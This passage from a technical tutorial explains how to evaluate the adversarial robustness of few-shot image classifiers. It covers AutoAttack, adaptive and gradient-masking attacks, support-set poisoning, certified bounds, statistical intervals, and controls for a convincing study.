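- APGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best image so far.
- APGD with a different loss aims at several wrong classes in turn.
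- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

The second attack uses a version of the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct score is 30 and the others are 10 and 5, the ratio is −0.8. Dividing all three scores by ten leaves it at −0.8, so a model can't hide behind large scores.

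Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack needs some adjustments for few-shot tasks. By default it targets nine wrong classes, but a five-way task has only four. The ratio above needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four, so a test on two beetle species would need a different loss.

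### Attacking the whole defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defences' designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. They advise attacking the complete system, including any input processing.

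An attack used to test a feature purifier should compute gradients through the backbone and the purifier together, as Dong and colleagues did. An attack on the backbone alone produces the kind of distortion that the purifier learned to remove, and doesn't search for distortions that the purifier leaves in place or makes worse.

Some modules have no useful gradient. Suppose a purifier rounds each feature to the nearest whole number. Changing a feature from 2.40 to 2.41 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, but raising it past 2.5 changes the output from 2 to 3. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack such modules by running them normally to compute the prediction, but computing the gradient as if they left their input unchanged. The attack then keeps raising the feature until it passes 2.5. For a defence with random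 parts, they average the gradient over many random draws.

Researchers studied nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable for attacks. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training was not among the seven. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken new defences since then.

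A tester can also attack the features directly. Tramèr and colleagues take an image from another class and alter the test image until its features at some inner layer match that image's. For the beetles, the attacker would alter a photograph of species A until its backbone features match those of a photograph of species B. This attack doesn't use the head's gradient, so a saturated head can't interfere with it.

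Subramanya and Pirsiavash checked for gradient masking in two ways. With five images per class, robust accuracy was 38.83% after 20 PGD steps and 38.62% after 200. It fell to zero when they raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 128/255. The budget check is more informative, because 200 steps achieve no more than 20 if the gradient is zero. Neither check replaces a gradient-free attack. Their calibrated centroids also take the square root of each feature, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. That could make gradients numerically unstable, which Athalye and colleagues describe as one cause of masking.

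### Reading suspicious tables

Published results can show some signs of a failed attack. A one-step attack should do less damage than an iterative one, and an attack without access to the model should do less than one with full access. An attack allowed much larger perturbations should do much more damage. Athalye and colleagues treat exceptions to these rules as warnings.

One exception is in Dong and colleagues' results for R-MAML with a ResNet-12 and 25 labels on Mini-ImageNet. Accuracy was higher under PGD-20 (45.78%) than under FGSM (44.75%), which takes only one gradient step. The difference is small, but each figure has a 95% interval of only ±0.38 points. PGD-20 probably got stuck on some images, and R-MAML's much lower accuracy under AutoAttack also suggests this. With five labels, accuracy was lower under PGD-20 (27.46%) than under FGSM (34.75%), as expected.

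The next table shows how accuracy with 25 labels changed as Dong and colleagues raised the PGD budget.

| Budget | Adversarial querying | R-MAML | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 48.51% | 54.53% | 57.12% |
| 8/255 | 30.80% | 45.78% | 50.71% |
| 12/255 | 15.42% | 41.75% | 47.39% |
| 16/255 | 8.13% | 38.25% | 42.43% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 removes 74% of the robust accuracy of adversarial querying, but only 16% of that of each of the other two methods. Those two may be more robust to large perturbations, or PGD may be failing to find the stronger attacks that the larger budget allows. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy of Dong and colleagues' method by only about three points, which suggests little gradient masking at that budget. Running AutoAttack at 16/255 would show whether the same is true at the larger budget.

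Baseline results can also be suspect. Both Dong and colleagues and Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested plain adversarial training on five-way Mini-ImageNet tasks with 25 labels, training against PGD-7 and testing against PGD-20, at a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracies they reported for it differ by 19 points.

| | Dong and colleagues | Subramanya and Pirsiavash |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60.65% | 59.30% |
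| Robust accuracy | 47.41% | 27.96% |
| Surviving share | 78% | 47% |
| Backbone | ResNet-12 | ResNet-18 |
| Head | Nearest class average | Linear, trained by gradient descent |
| Adversarial training | 100 epochs, learning rate starting at 0.05 | 250 epochs, learning rate of 0.1 |
| Test tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is almost the same, so the results differ almost entirely in how many correct predictions survive the attack. The number of tasks affects only the precision of an average and can't account for a 19-point difference. The published figures don't show which of the other differences matters, or whether the attack code differed. Someone could find out by giving both backbones the same head and attacking them with the same code, then changing one item at a time.

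Even a single team's results can change a lot between protocols. On Mini-ImageNet with five labels and a ResNet-18, Subramanya and Pirsiavash report 21.38% robust accuracy for calibrated centroids in their main tests and 35.59% under the attack and test settings from the R-MAML paper.

### What an average hides

With a linear head and five labels, Subramanya and Pirsiavash report 19.56 ± 0.45% robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet. The interval describes the average over 1,000 tasks. If *s* is the standard deviation between tasks, then

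$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{1000}}=0.45,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx7.3$$

If the results are roughly bell-shaped, 95% of them fall between about 5% and 34%. A developer has only one task, so the narrow interval does little to predict how her model will do.

Part of that spread comes from testing each task on a limited number of query images. With 75 images per task, for example, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The real differences between tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, because variances add (7.3² ≈ 4.6² + 5.6²).

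Comparing two defences on the same tasks removes much of this variation, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. Suppose each defence has a standard deviation of 7.3 points across tasks and their results correlate at 0.8. Over 1,000 shared tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is ±0.29 points. With separate tasks for each defence, it is ±0.64 points, which is too wide to confirm a gain of half a point.

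The developer can test her finished beetle classifier directly, but that takes labels too. With 200 test photographs and 30% robust accuracy, the 95% interval is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx\pm6.4\text{ points}$$

The true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%, even if the attack is as strong as possible. Those 200 labels are eight times as many as she had for training. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,000 labels.

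### Attacks on the support set

Everything so far concerns an attacker who changes the query images. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, study one who slightly alters some of the support images and leaves their labels alone. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x^*,\,g(x+\delta,y)),\,y^*\big)$$

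where *g* adapts the model to the support images *x* with labels *y*, and *f* then classifies the query images *x*\*. The gradient passes back through the adaptation, so the altered images work together to mislead it. A successful attack harms every later prediction, including those for images the attacker has never seen.

They attacked Simple CNAPs, which compares class averages but also adjusts its backbone to each support set. They defined the budget as 5% of the pixel range, or about 13/255. Changing 20% of the support images lowered accuracy on unseen, unaltered queries from 52.2% to 14.8% on tasks drawn from ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 7.2% on aircraft and from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits. Support sets held up to 500 images, so these figures don't show what would happen with 25. For the beetles, 20% would be one photograph of each species.

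The attack was much weaker when the target model had a different backbone from the one the attacker used. On CIFAR-100, with half the support images altered and a much larger budget, it cut accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model used to design it, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a similar model with another backbone. Inserting ordinary adversarial images into the second model's support set worked about as well, cutting accuracy to 29.9%. Oldewage and colleagues consider this poor transfer a barrier to real attacks, although many few-shot developers freeze a public backbone that an attacker can also download.

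*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) describes Meta-Attack, an earlier attack on the support set for an attacker who gets no feedback from the queries. Meta-Attack raises the loss on the support images themselves and relies on this also making the classifier perform worse on new images.

A robust backbone might help against such attacks because it limits how far an attack can move a photograph's features. If a head averages the features of five photographs and an attack can move those of one photograph by at most a distance *r*, the average moves by at most *r*/5. This bound doesn't apply to a learner that also adjusts its backbone to the support set. High accuracy on attacked queries also doesn't show that a model resists poisoning.

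### What a certificate adds

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. Subramanya and Pirsiavash report both for the CIFAR-FS backbone they trained with interval bound propagation. With calibrated centroids and one labelled image per class, clean accuracy was 37.72%, accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.12%, and verified accuracy was 23.25%. Apart from sampling error, the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore between 23.25% and 28.12%. The gap is the 4.87% of images for which PGD found no adversarial example but the verification method could not prove that none exists.

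Interval bounds often fail to prove that a robust model is robust. Suppose two units both copy an input that can range from 2 to 3, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Interval bounds track each unit's range separately, so they include the impossible case where one unit is 2 and the other is 3, and they give a range of −1 to 1 for the result.

The guarantee also reduces accuracy on clean images. With the same architecture and head, a backbone trained against PGD had 48.89% clean and 27.16% robust accuracy. The certified backbone is about as robust under PGD, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower. The proof also assumes that the support images are clean.

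Randomised smoothing, which also gives guarantees, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that its guarantees typically cover only changes smaller than those people fail to notice, and that it needs a lot of computation.

### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose a team claims that its defence makes the beetle classifier robust with 25 labels. The team should first run its attack on a natural backbone with the same head and the same 25 photographs. If accuracy doesn't fall to nearly zero, the attack is probably too weak to test the defence.

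The team also needs plain adversarial training as a baseline, with the same backbone, head, weight averaging and tuning effort. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the model has a text encoder, the team also needs a baseline that uses no labelled images. All results should appear next to the 20% that a model would score by always giving the same answer.

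To measure how the number of labels affects robustness, the team should change only that number. It could draw 100 photographs per species and train on the first 1, 5, 20 and 100, keeping the backbone, test images and attack the same. The label count should include photographs used to choose settings, and the pre-training data should exclude the beetle species.

Researchers should attack each model with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and an attack designed for the complete defence, raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. Papers should state budgets in units of 1/255, since a figure like 0.05 can mean different things on different pixel scales. They should report results for support-set attacks separately and say how many images were altered.

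One set of 25 photographs can't support a general claim. The team should repeat the comparison on many tasks, using the same tasks for every method, and report the average, the spread and the results on the worst tenth of tasks. If it also publishes the trained backbones and the list of tasks, other researchers can run stronger attacks on the same models.
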